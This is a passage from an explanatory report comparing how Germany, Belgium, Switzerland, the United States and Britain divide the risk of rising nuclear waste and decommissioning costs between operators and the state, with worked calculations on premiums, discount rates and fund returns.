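In the last scenario, Germany moves the waste from its scattered stores to one central store by 2080. This saves money on containers and security, so the required return falls again if the repository closes later than 2120. The paper's headline range, 5.91 to 6.63 percent, runs from the shortest delay to the most expensive version of the central store. The largest payment, 31.07 billion euros, is more than the utilities paid in 2017.

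Delay explains only part of the gap. In the model, KENFO would need a return of 5.56 percent even on the legal timetable, almost two percentage points more than its original target. A delayed site raises the required return by another 0.35 to 0.79 points and adds about 6.5 to 17.8 billion euros to the 11.25 billion shortfall that would have existed anyway.

The gap on the legal timetable is puzzling because the model uses the same 2015 study and growth rates as the government. Awawda and Wimmers updated the study with actual and planned spending, which may explain part of the gap. They may also charge KENFO for costs that other waste producers share. In their overview of spending, they count all of Konrad as KENFO's expense and list 1,157 million euros of planned costs for 2025. KENFO actually paid 823 million that year.

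The model's required return is also surprisingly sensitive to inflation. Raising the inflation rate from 1.6 to 1.72 percent increases the required return under the legal timetable from about 5.6 to 6.18 percent. If every bill grows 0.12 points faster each year, the fund should need to earn only about 0.12 points more, not almost 0.6. Something in the model magnifies the effect, so its exact percentages are less reliable than its finding that delay makes the fund's task harder.

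Awawda and Wimmers expect the true costs to be higher than in their model. Its main weakness is the 2015 cost data, which are based on the abandoned Gorleben design and are, in their view, probably too low. They had no better source because nobody has published a comprehensive estimate since. The model also leaves out delays in building the repository, problems with containers and transport, protests, and further trouble at Konrad. For the site search, they rely on BGE's view of the risks, which was too optimistic according to the 2024 report for BASE.

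Assuming a constant return also makes the fund look safer than it is. Losses do more damage when a fund is paying large bills, because it has to sell investments at low prices and then has less invested when prices recover. A fund can therefore earn the required return on average and still run out of money.

The study supports the view that the 2017 payment left too little margin for delays, but it does not support a precise estimate of the shortfall. KENFO's target of 3.97 percent and the model's 5.56 percent cannot both be right for the same costs and timetable. Resolving the difference would require a new public cost study that includes the yearly payments each side expects KENFO to make.

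### Did the deal let the utilities off too lightly?

Bontrup believes his 2016 criticism has been confirmed and argues that the utilities, as the polluters, are paying too little of the long-term cost. One reply is that the state received 24.1 billion euros while the companies could still pay.

The utilities have not collapsed since, though the state may still have been right to worry about the more distant future. But it could have collected the money early without releasing them from the duty to top it up, so the fairness of the deal depends largely on whether 6.2 billion euros was a high enough price for that release.

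The results from Awawda and Wimmers allow a rough test of whether the premium was high enough. At 3.7 percent a year, it would have grown to about 8.1 billion euros by the end of 2024. In their model, the fund is 11.25 billion short on the legal timetable even with this money. Without it, the gap would have been about 19.4 billion, and the utilities would still have been liable for it. The state therefore accepted about 42 percent of what it might eventually have been owed. With the longest delay at the existing stores, that share falls to about 22 percent.

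On these numbers, the premium was fair only if the state expected to recover less than 42 percent of the shortfall from the companies, or less than 22 percent in the case of a long delay. That is a pessimistic view of large utilities with liable parent companies, though perhaps not an absurd one for debts that may fall due in 2080. If KENFO's target is correct, the gap is much smaller and the premium looks far more reasonable. The dispute over whether the premium was fair is therefore mostly about the cost estimate.

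The government still expects the fund to suffice. Specifically, the Bundesumweltministerium expects KENFO to earn enough to cover the storage and disposal costs *on which the payment was based*. This does not address whether those costs were set too low, and according to the same report, no reliable estimate exists for the site search. KENFO does review its expected costs regularly, and its target return is better evidence for the government's position. But the target covers costs only until 2099, and many of the simulated repositories close after that.

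Some of the extra cost will come from the state's own decisions. It would be hard to blame the utilities if the government chose the slower option of exploratory mines, for example. But the state's own 2016 commission had already warned that the search would miss its target, so the state could have charged for the expected delay. The utilities might then have paid more or kept the duty to top up the fund.

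Because the utilities were released from liability, taxpayers now carry the whole risk of a shortfall, though they would also benefit from any surplus. They would cover a shortfall gradually, by paying the yearly storage and disposal costs that KENFO could no longer reimburse.

Awawda and Wimmers suggest speeding up the search, for instance by exploring above and below ground at the same time or concentrating on one type of rock. They also propose that the government consider adding money now, as Britain has done with its own fund. This would shift some of the cost from future taxpayers to people who used nuclear electricity. Parliament would first have to change the 2017 law, which bars the federal government from topping up KENFO. Waiting would make the payment larger. A gap of 11.25 billion euros at the end of 2024 would take about 28 billion to close 25 years later, assuming a return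 of 3.7 percent.

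## What did Belgium's agreement with Engie cap, and what did it leave open?

Belgium's 2023 agreement with the energy company Engie fixed what Engie pays for the long-term care of radioactive waste from all seven Belgian reactors at 15 billion euros in 2022 money. The state bears any rise in the cost of the waste it takes over. The cap covers an agreed quantity of waste, packaged to agreed standards, and Engie pays extra for anything above that quantity. Engie also still has to dismantle the reactors, whatever that costs. Since April 2026, the two sides have been negotiating a state purchase of the whole fleet, which could move dismantling to the state as well.

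### Why an electricity deal included the waste

In 2003, Belgium decided to close its reactors after 40 years of operation. The last two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, were due to shut in 2025. Engie, the French group whose subsidiary Electrabel runs the fleet, had been planning its exit from Belgian nuclear power since 2020 and had stopped all studies on running the plants longer. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas ran short, the government asked Engie in March 2022 to keep these two reactors running for ten more years.

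The government had little bargaining power. Belgium argued that only Electrabel had the permits and know-how to run the plants, according to the European Commission's *State aid SA.106107 (2024/N)* (2024), the decision that opened an investigation into the deal. Engie refused from the start to consider the extension unless the state shared the risks and settled the waste costs of all seven reactors. The energy minister, Tinne Van der Straeten, told a committee of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2023) that the government's negotiators had started with a mandate to keep the operator responsible for dismantling and spent fuel and make it pay all the costs.

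Engie was concerned that its debt had no upper limit. Under the old rules, it paid ONDRAF, the state agency that manages radioactive waste, a fee for each package of waste. If the fee later proved too low, ONDRAF could demand more, even decades after the plants had stopped earning money.

Like Germany, Belgium wanted to secure the money early, but it also needed Engie's electricity. This makes the waste price harder to judge on its own, because Engie could accept a higher price for the waste in return for better terms on the electricity, or the reverse. The electricity terms were generous. The state and Electrabel each own half of BE-NUC, a new company that owns about 90 percent of the two reactors. The state pays the owners the difference when the market price of electricity is below an agreed level, and they pay the state when it is above that level. According to the European Commission,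 the whole package was designed to give the owners a 7 percent return.

### From outline terms to payment

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2023 | Outline terms; Engie begins technical studies |
| 29 June 2023 | Revised terms, with the waste price and acceptance criteria |
| 21 July 2023 | Binding framework agreement |
| 13 December 2023 | Final agreement |
| 18 April 2024 | Parliament passes the necessary laws |
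| 22 July 2024 | European Commission opens an in-depth investigation |
| 21 February 2025 | European Commission approves the revised plans |
| March 2025 | Deal closes; first instalment, 11.5 billion euros |
| Restart of the two reactors | Second instalment, 3.5 billion euros |
| 16 December 2025 | European Commission publishes its approval decision |

Each instalment covers a different type of waste, according to World Nuclear News' *Deal finalised for Belgian reactor restarts in November*. The first pays for the long-lived and highly radioactive waste that is to go deep underground. The second pays for short-lived waste of low or intermediate radioactivity and fell due once Doel 4 and Tihange 3 were producing power again under the extension. FANC (2025), the nuclear safety regulator, cleared Tihange 3 to restart in July 2025. It later approved the plan for Doel 4, according to The Brussels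 Times' *Nuclear reactor Doel 4 to continue operations until 2035* (2025).

Both instalments grow by 3 percent a year from the end of 2022. The first had risen to about 12.3 billion euros by March 2025, and the second to about 3.8 billion by that autumn. The price was calculated using the same 3 percent as the discount rate, so the wait for EU approval did not change its present value.

Synatom, an Electrabel subsidiary, already held 8.8 billion of the 15 billion euros as provisions at the end of 2022. Electrabel and two companies of the French group EDF, which own smaller shares in some of the reactors, had to transfer the remaining 6.2 billion to Synatom. About 1 billion of that was provisions for waste from running the plants, which Synatom had not managed until then. The other 5.2 billion was the risk premium.

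### How Belgium arrived at 15 billion euros

The calculation began with 18.2 billion euros of provisions for the whole clean-up. The parties went through the work stage by stage and assigned 9.8 billion to tasks that the state would pay for and 8.4 billion to tasks that Engie would keep. The European Commission's *Decyzja Komisji (UE) 2025/2370* (2025), the final decision in the case, breaks the state's part down by type of waste:

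| Million euros | Category A | Category B | Category C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cost estimate | 1,465 | 496 | 4,797 | 6,758 |
| Contingencies | 145 | 179 | 2,732 | 3,056 |
| Base amount | 1,611 | 675 | 7,528 | 9,815 |
| Risk premium | 1,889 | 325 | 2,972 | 5,185 |
| Price | 3,500 | 1,000 | 10,500 | 15,000 |

Category A is short-lived waste, which is to go to a surface site at Dessel. Category B is long-lived waste of low or intermediate radioactivity. Category C is highly radioactive waste, including spent fuel. ONDRAF assumes that B and C will go into a repository 400 metres down in clay, which would start taking waste in 2070 and finish in 2135. The repository has no site yet.

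For the premium, ONDRAF estimated the cost of problems that were possible but less likely than not. The largest item concerned the repository. The base amount assumed a total building cost of 12 billion euros, of which nuclear power plants account for about 55 percent. ONDRAF considered the 12 billion euro estimate as likely to be too low as too high. The premium raised this estimate to a level that, according to ONDRAF's model, had a 70 percent chance of being enough, and added the cost of digging to 600 metres instead of 400.

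| Part of the premium | Billion euros |
|---|---|
| More expensive or deeper repository | about 4.0 |
| Longer or more expensive storage | about 0.5 |
| Extra treatment of category A waste | 0.9 |
| Deduction for preparation work moved to Engie | −0.5 |
| Remainder | about 0.3 |
| Total | 5.2 |

Belgium based its premium on estimates of particular risks, while Germany derived its premium from the ratio between two cost figures. Belgium's method still leaves the state with a substantial risk, because there is a 30 percent chance that the money will fall short.

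The division by category is also less reliable than the total. ONDRAF's list attributes about 4 billion euros to the repository, but categories B and C, the waste meant for it, have a combined premium of only 3.3 billion. Category A has a premium of 117 percent, although it is the easiest waste to deal with. This may be because some of it could prove unsuitable for the surface site and have to go underground.

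### Was the premium 43 percent or 53 percent?

When Van der Straeten presented the agreement in July 2023, she described it as 10.5 billion euros of provisions plus a premium of 4.5 billion, or 43 percent. A year later, Belgium told the European Commission that the base amount was 9.815 billion and the premium 5.185 billion, or 52.83 percent. The total was 15 billion both times, so the higher percentage brought the state no extra money.

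A review of the provisions probably explains part of the change. The CPN, a public body that checks them every three years, finished its review that July and cut the provisions for dismantling by 642 million euros. The government kept some of that amount in the price and counted it as premium. This favoured the state, because Engie could have asked for a lower price instead.

Belgium pointed out to the Commission that its premium was well above both Germany's 35.47 percent and the range of 34 to 43 percent that Germany had presented as plausible in its own case. On the minister's earlier figures, Belgium's premium would have been at the top of that range.

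These percentages depend on what each country includes in its base amount. Belgium's already includes 3.1 billion euros of contingencies. The full price is about 2.2 times the basic cost estimate without them. This ratio is a better sign of caution than the premium alone, though contingencies are included because large projects regularly use them up.

### How cautious is a 3 percent discount rate?

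Belgium used a discount rate of 3 percent, made up of 2 percent inflation and a 1 percent real return. This looks much safer than Germany's 4.58 percent.

Most of that difference disappears once cost growth is taken into account. Germany assumed that nuclear costs would rise by about 3.6 percent a year, and Belgium assumed 2 percent. In both countries, the invested money is supposed to grow faster than the costs by a little less than 1 percent a year.

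Germany's fund needs high returns, while Belgium's can manage with modest ones as long as costs rise no faster than ordinary prices. The CPN warned the government that this condition might not hold, because construction prices had been rising faster than the assumed 2 percent.

The effect is easy to estimate. Belgium put the average waiting time for spent fuel costs at 30 years. For a bill of 1 billion euros in today's prices that falls due in 30 years, the fund needs

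1 billion × 1.02^30 / 1.03^30 ≈ 0.75 billion euros

If costs grow by 3.6 percent a year, as Germany assumed, it needs

1 billion × 1.036^30 / 1.03^30 ≈ 1.19 billion euros

That is about 60 percent more, which exceeds the 52.83 percent premium. The contingencies in the base amount might cover the gap, and the fund may well earn more than 3 percent. A return of 4 percent, roughly KENFO's target, would reduce the sum needed to about 0.89 billion. But Belgium's larger premium and lower discount rate do not automatically make its price safer than Germany's.

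### Who holds the money

A new public institution, Hedera, receives the payments, invests them and pays for managing the waste. ONDRAF was already responsible for the long-term work, so the duty to act stayed with it. The agreement transferred the duties to fund the work and top up any shortfall to Hedera, which now holds them on behalf of the state.

By law, Hedera may spend the money only on storing and disposing of this waste, so a government cannot use it to cover a budget deficit. The fund answers to parliament, where Bombled (2025) reported for the energy committee on the fund's budget and strategic plan for 2026. Van der Straeten told the committee in 2023 that Belgium had no other fund of this size. She also estimated the total cost of the clean-up, including Engie's part, at about 60 billion euros in the prices of the years when the work takes place.

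Hedera also has some control over spending. Every five years, ONDRAF must submit a plan with costs, and Hedera can reject the plan after hearing the CPN's opinion. A more detailed plan follows each year. Hedera pays ONDRAF's invoices only if they match the approved plans and reflect the actual cost of completed work.

These checks matter more after a transfer. Before the cap, Engie had to pay ONDRAF's costs, so it had a strong reason to challenge them. It no longer has that reason when the waste is within the agreed volume, and both the agency that spends the money and the fund that pays belong to the state.

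### When waste fails the criteria or exceeds the volume

Although Engie pays in advance, the state takes financial responsibility for each package only after checking it. The agreement sets acceptance criteria for every type of package. Waste generally has to arrive in a solid, stable form, and spent fuel has to be in dry casks rather than cooling pools. Engie has to build another store for those casks and pay for all the preparation. It also has to hand over technical reports, drawings and computer models so that ONDRAF knows what it is receiving.

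If a waste package fails the criteria, Engie remains liable for it and must correct it. If the waste cannot meet the criteria for reasons outside anyone's control, the two sides negotiate new ones, and an outside expert intervenes if they cannot agree. Van der Straeten described this procedure to the committee in 2023.

The criteria also protect Engie, because if the eventual disposal sites impose stricter requirements than the agreement does, the state has to pay for treating waste it has already accepted. The 0.9 billion euros of premium for category A reflects this risk. Germany's rules for the Konrad repository divide the risk in much the same way.

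The 15 billion euros also buys a fixed amount of space, measured in volume credits. The unit is roughly a cubic metre for category A waste, while for category C it is a metre of tunnel in the planned repository. Packages that are more likely to need further treatment use more credit than their size alone would require, which gives Engie a reason to prepare them well.

Once Engie has used its credits in a category, it pays a fee for each additional one. If *P* is the price for the category, *V* the number of credits it includes and *M* the estimated cost of handling one more, then

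fee = (*P* / *V* + *M*) / 2

If the average price is 1 million euros per credit and one more unit of waste would cost the state 0.6 million, the fee is 0.8 million euros. The fee is higher than the additional cost because the extra waste adds risk, but lower than the average price because Engie has already paid for the tunnels and buildings.

The fee rises by 3 percent a year from the end of 2022. If disposal costs rise faster than that, the state's margin on each additional unit shrinks, and the fee may eventually fall below the cost. So Engie keeps the risk of producing too much waste, but the state bears some of the risk that handling it becomes more expensive.

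Belgium argued that the credits encourage Engie to produce less waste. They do so only if Engie expects to reach the limit, because the state does not refund unused credits and Engie would otherwise save only its own packaging costs. The limits are probably close enough to affect Engie's decisions, since they are based on the best available estimate of how much waste there will be, and Belgium had not yet dismantled a power reactor when it agreed to them.

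The 15 billion euros does not cover two kinds of waste. The first is waste from the ten extra years of operation, which BE-NUC and Luminus, an EDF company that owns the remaining tenth of the two reactors, pay for separately. The estimated cost is about 0.9 million euros per fuel assembly, of which 0.6 million is the volume fee. Because the state owns half of BE-NUC, it bears almost half of this cost.

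The second is category X, the agreement's name for waste that nobody had identified by the end of 2022 but that may turn up during dismantling. The state takes it over only after both sides have agreed on technical conditions and a price, so the agreement sets no cap for this waste.

### The European Commission's doubts

Like Germany's transfer, the deal needed approval under EU state aid rules. EU Reporter's *Nuclear energy* explains that the support had to be necessary and proportionate. The Commission accepted from the outset that the state had good reason to take over the waste liabilities, since their cost was uncertain and the money had to be available when needed. But when it opened its investigation in July 2024, it expressed doubts about how Belgium had arrived at the price of 15 billion euros.

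The Commission's wider concern was that the package relieved the owners of too much risk. The electricity contract already protected them from low prices. The state also offered loans, a minimum payment towards operating costs and capital, and its own investment as half-owner of the reactors. The Commission could not see why all of these were necessary.

Belgium responded by changing parts of the electricity support. For example, the company that sells the reactors' power originally had too little reason to cut output during a glut, so the revised terms give it 20 percent of the extra revenue from reducing output when prices are negative. Belgium also added safeguards in case Engie's own trading arm bids to sell the power.

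It did not change the waste price or the rules on volumes and criteria. Instead, it supplied more evidence for them, especially for the discount rate. In March 2023, the CPN had recommended 3.17 percent for the first 30 years and 2.17 percent for the next 30. Consultants hired by Belgium converted this into a single rate and repeated the calculation with later market data:

| Date | Single rate using the CPN's method (percent) |
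|---|---|
| CPN's advice, March 2023 | 2.82 |
| Final agreement, December 2023 | 3.23 |
| Notification to the European Commission, June 2024 | 3.04 |
| Opening of the investigation, July 2024 | 3.08 |

Belgium's 3 percent discount rate was therefore slightly too high by the standard of March 2023 and slightly cautious at every later date. For costs that fall due after 30 years, using 2.82 percent would have raised the base amount by only about 5 percent, or roughly 0.5 billion euros. Belgium said it kept one rate because the talks lasted a year and a half and the price would otherwise have moved with the bond market.

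Belgium also argued, less convincingly, that the price gave Engie no advantage because a private investor would have accepted the same risk for the same money. This is almost impossible to test because there is no private market for such risks.

The European Commission approved the revised plans in February 2025 after concluding that the support was limited to the minimum necessary, according to MLex's *Belgian nuclear reactor state aid approval published by EU* (2025). As in the German case, approval does not mean that the price was high enough.

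### What stayed with Engie

Engie must still dismantle all seven reactors, prepare their waste for transfer, and store spent fuel at the plants until 2050. The provisions for this work came to 8.4 billion euros when the parties divided the liabilities. That amount is not a cap, because Electrabel and the EDF companies must still top up the provisions if they fall short.

In 2026, ONDRAF estimated that dismantling might require nearly 3 billion euros more, about a third of the 8.4 billion. Under the 2023 agreement, the companies would have to pay this. If Belgium had included dismantling in the transfer at the value of the provisions, the increase would have used up almost all of even a 35 percent premium within three years.

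The one exception is that the state pays for any increase in dismantling costs caused by running Doel 4 and Tihange 3 for longer. Electrabel has to prove the increase, and the state's contribution is a single payment that cannot rise later. The two sides failed to agree on the amount in time and had to ask the CPN to decide.

Engie guarantees Electrabel's duties without limit and cannot withdraw the guarantee. It covers dismantling, the fees for extra waste and the repayment of loans from Synatom. The principle is "pay first, discuss later", so Engie cannot delay a payment by disputing it.

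In return, Belgium released Electrabel's businesses outside Europe from the CPN's supervision. Engie has to leave at least 4 billion euros of assets in Electrabel when the deal closes. The CPN must also approve Electrabel's decisions to move capital above a threshold of 150 to 250 million euros, down from 750 million. These rules make it harder for Engie to empty the subsidiary, but with fewer assets there, the state relies more on Engie itself remaining solvent.

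### Talks on buying the whole fleet

In late April 2026, the Belgian government and Engie began negotiating a state purchase of all seven reactors, two running and five closed. The state would also take on their staff and the duty to dismantle them. Engie would then complete the exit it had wanted in 2020.

The two sides have been unable to agree on what the fleet is worth because it combines a source of income with a large debt. Doel 4 and Tihange 3 can earn money until 2035, but the state already owns half of BE-NUC. The closed plants bring only costs, and the provisions that come with them may be too small. If ONDRAF's estimate is right, a state that takes over dismantling should ask for nearly 3 billion euros on top of the existing provisions, plus a premium for the risk of further increases. Engie could conceivably have to pay the state to take the fleet.

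Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws that would allow the government to nationalise the plants if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). This could be expensive, because the 2023 agreement entitles Engie to compensation if Belgium passes laws aimed specifically at nuclear operators that worsen its terms. A forced purchase might well count, but a court or arbitrators would have to decide that and set the amount.

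The negotiators missed their first two deadlines, at the end of September and on 4 November, as The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* (2026) reported. They then moved the target date for the main terms to 12 December 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

A purchase would also undermine the safeguards in the 2023 agreement. The acceptance criteria and volume fees protect taxpayers because a private company pays when waste is badly packaged or exceeds the limit. If the state owned the plants, it would be paying itself. To keep taxpayers protected, a new agreement would have to keep Engie liable for these costs or charge it for them in advance.

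### The German and Belgian terms compared

The table shows the Belgian terms before any purchase. Its Belgian amounts are in 2022 values, before the yearly increase of 3 percent.

| | Germany | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | July 2017 | Two instalments, from March 2025 |
| Base amount | 17.9 billion euros | 9.8 billion euros |
| Risk premium | 6.2 billion euros (35.47 percent on the base amount before interest) | 5.2 billion euros (52.83 percent) |
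| Total | 24.1 billion euros | 15 billion euros |
| Basis of the premium | Ratio of two cost figures | Estimated cost of particular risks |
| Discount rate | 4.58 percent | 3 percent |
| Assumed cost growth | About 3.6 percent a year | 2 percent a year |
| Fund | KENFO | Hedera |
| Duty to top up for accepted waste | State | State |
| Waste that fails the criteria | Operator puts it right | Operator puts it right |
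| Limit on volume | No volume credits | Fee for each credit above the limit |
| Storage of spent fuel at the plants | State company since 2019 | Engie until 2050 |
| Dismantling | Utilities, without a cap | Engie and EDF companies, without a cap |
| Parent company's liability | Set by law | Guarantee from Engie, required by law |

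## How have other arrangements divided the risk of rising costs?

Germany and Belgium each charged nuclear companies a premium and then took over the duty to cover any shortfall in the money for waste the state had accepted. Switzerland leaves that duty with the operators and every five years re-estimates what they owe. The United States charged utilities a fee to take away their spent fuel, never collected the fuel, and now pays them damages. Britain guaranteed its decommissioning fund and has added about 10.7 billion pounds of public money since 2020. Under European Union law on storing carbon dioxide underground, a site passes to the state only after the operator has shown that the gas will stay there.

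### Switzerland: operators pay when the estimate rises

Switzerland has one fund for dismantling its nuclear plants and another for disposing of waste after they close. A public body, STENFO, supervises both. *Costs and financing*, by the industry association swissnuclear, explains that the owners make yearly payments over 50 years of operation and that investment returns provide the rest.

Every five years, the owners must prepare a new cost study. The nuclear safety regulator, ENSI, checks it with the help of outside experts, and STENFO uses it to set the owners' payments for the next five years. The study the owners submitted in October 2021 covers payments from 2022 to 2026, according to ENSI (2026).

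Swissinfo's *Extra CHF1bn needed to decommission Swiss nuclear plants* reported that an earlier review raised Switzerland's expected bill by 1.1 billion francs, to 24.6 billion. The operators have to cover this increase of about 5 percent. In Germany, the same increase would reduce KENFO's safety margin, and taxpayers might eventually have to pay for it.

Operators make the first estimate of what they will owe, and they have a reason to keep it low. A low estimate only postpones payment for a healthy company, but it would be worth more to one that expects to fail before the money is due. The regulator's check on the estimates therefore matters most for the weakest operators.

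Corrections also become harder to pay for as a plant gets older. Suppose a new study finds that a fund will need an extra 100 million francs by the time the payments end. If the fund earns a yearly return of *r* and the owner has *m* yearly payments left, each payment has to rise by

100 million × *r* / ((1 + *r*)^*m* − 1)

At a return of 2 percent, raising an extra 100 million francs takes 9.1 million a year over ten yearly payments, or 49.5 million a year over two. The two reactors at Beznau have already run for more than 50 years. Gösgen will reach that age in 2029 and Leibstadt in 2034, so if future studies raise the cost estimate, little time will remain to spread the increase over yearly payments.

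The Swiss Nuclear Energy Act also sets out what happens if an operator cannot pay. Each owner has its own share of the fund and must cover any shortfall from its other assets. If an owner proves it can't, the fund pays the bill with the other owners' money, which the first owner must repay with interest. If it can't repay, the other owners make up the difference in proportion to their contributions. If even they cannot reasonably bear the cost, Parliament decides whether the federal government should help.

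This puts several companies between a failed operator and the taxpayer, but they could all get into financial trouble at once. Switzerland has few plants, and the same groups hold shares in several of them. KKG's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, the annual report of the company that owns Gösgen, lists managers from the utilities Alpiq and Axpo on the company's board, and Axpo also runs Beznau. A long fall in electricity prices would weaken both groups. Taxpayers are also more exposed to the risk than the law suggests, because cantons and cities own much of the Swiss electricity industry.

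### The United States: a fee for a service that never began

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, American utilities signed contracts for the Department of Energy to dispose of their spent fuel. They paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and the department promised to start collecting the fuel by 31 January 1998. TheBlaze's *You Probably Never Noticed This Fee on Your Electric Bill* (2014) quotes a CNN report that the fee added 15 to 20 cents to an average monthly bill.

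The fee was supposed to protect taxpayers from rising costs. Each year, the department had to check whether the fee would cover the full cost of disposal and propose a change if it would not. But the rate stayed the same for three decades while consumer prices more than doubled. A later increase would also have raised nothing from plants that had already closed, because they no longer produced electricity to charge for.

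The government spent about $7 billion on a planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada before abandoning it. In 2013, a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Energy could not keep charging for disposal without properly assessing the cost, and the department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014. Most commercial spent fuel is still at reactor sites. A quarter of those sites no longer have a working reactor, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

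The Nuclear Waste Fund has grown, partly because nobody has built the repository it is meant to pay for. According to the Department of Energy, the fund held about 51.4 billion dollars at the end of September 2025, 1.9 billion more than a year earlier. The state-by-state figures in the department's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* add up to net payments of about 21.6 billion dollars, so more than half of the balance comes from interest.

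The utilities had to keep storing the fuel, and they sued the government for the cost. Courts awarded them damages, which the government pays from the Judgment Fund, a Treasury account for claims against it (Cawley 2009). An appeals court had ruled in 2002 that the government could not cover these storage costs from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which holds money collected from electricity customers. Taxpayers therefore pay for the delay, while the money in that fund remains unused.

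By July 2009, the government had paid 565 million dollars in damages and expected the total to exceed 12 billion if it began collecting spent fuel by 2020. By 2024, it had paid about 11.1 billion and expected to pay another 37.6 to 44.5 billion, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024). The new total of about 49 to 56 billion dollars is at least four times the 2009 estimate and roughly as large as the waste fund. The low and high estimates of future payments each rose by about 3.5 billion in a single year.

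### Britain: a guarantee that proved expensive

Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund pays for decommissioning eight power stations now run by French-owned EDF Energy. It began with 223 million pounds in 1996, when the government privatised the stations' previous owner, British Energy. British Energy ran into financial trouble within a few years, and as part of its restructuring in 2005, the government agreed to cover any shortfall in the fund.

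EDF bought the stations in 2009 with this guarantee in place. It still pays into the fund, but in the financial year 2024–25 it contributed only 29 million pounds, while the fund paid out about 600 million, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025).

The government put 5.07 billion pounds into the fund in July 2020 and another 5.61 billion in March 2022. According to the National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022), it made the 2020 payment because the estimated cost of decommissioning had risen by more than 2 billion pounds and the fund's investments had earned too little. Most of the fund's money was in the National Loans Fund, a Treasury account that paid almost no interest at the time, so the state was making up for low returns on money it had itself borrowed.

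The payment in 2022 was mainly a response to a rise in corporation tax from 19 to 25 percent. According to an explanation published by the UK Parliament, the rise was so expensive because the fund pays tax on the growth of its investments and plans to let some of them grow for decades before using them. If it paid this tax every year, a pound earning 7.3 percent before tax would grow to about £5.60 after 30 years at the old rate, but only £4.95 at the new one. Much of the money paid to cover the tax rise should eventually return to the Treasury as tax, so the payment overstates what the stations have cost the public.

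The rising cost estimates are a more lasting problem. Between 2004–05 and 2021, the expected bill almost doubled after inflation, reaching 23.5 billion pounds. It grew about 4 percent a year above inflation, twice the 1.97 percent that Germany assumed when it priced its transfer. The British figure includes dismantling, which the German payment does not cover, but it still shows how much nuclear cost estimates can rise in less than two decades.

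EDF had little reason to hold costs down under the old agreements, because the fund reimbursed all of its qualifying costs and the government had only limited powers to reject a plan as too expensive. The National Audit Office reported that a closed station costs about 140 million pounds a year to maintain while it still holds fuel, compared with 25 to 35 million once the fuel has gone. Each year of delay in removing fuel from a station therefore costs the fund more than 100 million pounds.

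Under new agreements in 2021, EDF could gain or lose up to 100 million pounds, mostly depending on how well it removed the fuel. EDF estimated that this work would cost between 3.1 and 8.0 billion pounds across seven stations, depending on the scenario. The maximum penalty is only about 2 percent of the difference between those two figures. Still, EDF emptied the first station, Hunterston B, on time and at the lower end of the cost estimates, which earned it a bonus.

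Once a station is free of fuel, it passes to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a state body whose subsidiary dismantles it. Hunterston B was transferred in April 2026. Hinkley Point B followed by early October, according to World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point B becomes second AGR plant transferred for decommissioning* (2026). In 2021, the government had irrevocably agreed to take all seven stations before the authority knew their exact condition. Belgium's acceptance criteria guard against this problem for waste by letting the state refuse a package that fails inspection.

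The Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Hunterston B becomes first UK AGR Site to transfer to Government* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the fund held 16.2 billion pounds in the National Loans Fund and 4.5 billion in other investments. It had paid out about 2.8 billion since it began. Its 2025 accounts put future spending through 2121 at 27.2 billion pounds. The fund earned 5.0 percent in 2024–25, slightly more than its target, but its five-year average of 3.6 percent was well below the 4.8 percent it needed.

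The fund projected a surplus in those accounts, but its forecast looks optimistic. It expects the investments outside the National Loans Fund, then worth 4.1 billion pounds, to exceed 30 billion in today's money in about 30 years. At the target return of 7.3 percent, they would grow to about 34 billion, but with inflation of 2 percent that would be worth only about 19 billion in today's money. Reaching 30 billion would therefore require higher returns or further payments into these investments.

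The government may also be changing how it funds decommissioning. In July, parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, sent its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury* (2026) about "the decision to no longer pre-fund decommissioning". If the state stops saving in advance, future taxpayers will have to pay for more of the work as it happens.

To spend the fund's money on dismantling, the state also needs room in its budget. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Main Estimate 2026-27* counts the work, which the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority oversees for the department, towards the department's capital budget but does not count the fund's payments as budget income. The Treasury has agreed in principle to provide extra room, initially estimated at 115 million pounds for 2026–27. Without it, the work would have to compete with the department's other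 projects even though the fund could pay for it.

Britain has nevertheless offered a similar guarantee for Sizewell C, a power station now under construction. Taxpayers will pay any final shortfall in its decommissioning fund (Public Accounts Committee, *Sizewell C*, 2026).

### Carbon storage: evidence before transfer

Companies can capture carbon dioxide from factories and power stations and inject it into rock deep underground, where it has to stay permanently. No company can be expected to survive that long, so *Directive 2009/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) lets responsibility pass to the state, only some time after the site has closed. Until the transfer, the operator has to monitor the site and repair leaks. Inspectors visit at least once a year until three years after closure, and then every five years.

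Article 18, in the chapter *Operation, Closure and Post-Closure Obligations*, sets four conditions for a transfer:

- All available evidence indicates that the gas will remain completely and permanently contained.
- At least 20 years have passed since closure, unless the authority is convinced sooner that the gas will stay in place.
- The operator has made the payment that Article 20 requires.
- The operator has sealed the site and removed the injection equipment.

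To meet the condition on containment, the operator must show that the gas is behaving as modelled, that no leak is detectable and that the site is becoming more stable. The European Commission's *Guidance Document 3* (2016) advises national authorities on judging this evidence. The Commission can comment on a draft decision to approve a transfer, but the national authority makes the final decision.

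The payment must cover at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring. How well this protects the state depends on the discount rate. Suppose monitoring costs 1 million euros a year and investments outgrow that cost by 1 percent a year, roughly the margin that Germany and Belgium assumed for nuclear waste. Thirty years of monitoring then requires about 26 million euros upfront, while monitoring forever requires 100 million. With a margin of 3 percent, they require about 20 and 33 million. The state may be able to monitor less over time, but the minimum payment includes nothing for repairing a leak. Countries can ask for more to reflect a site's risks.

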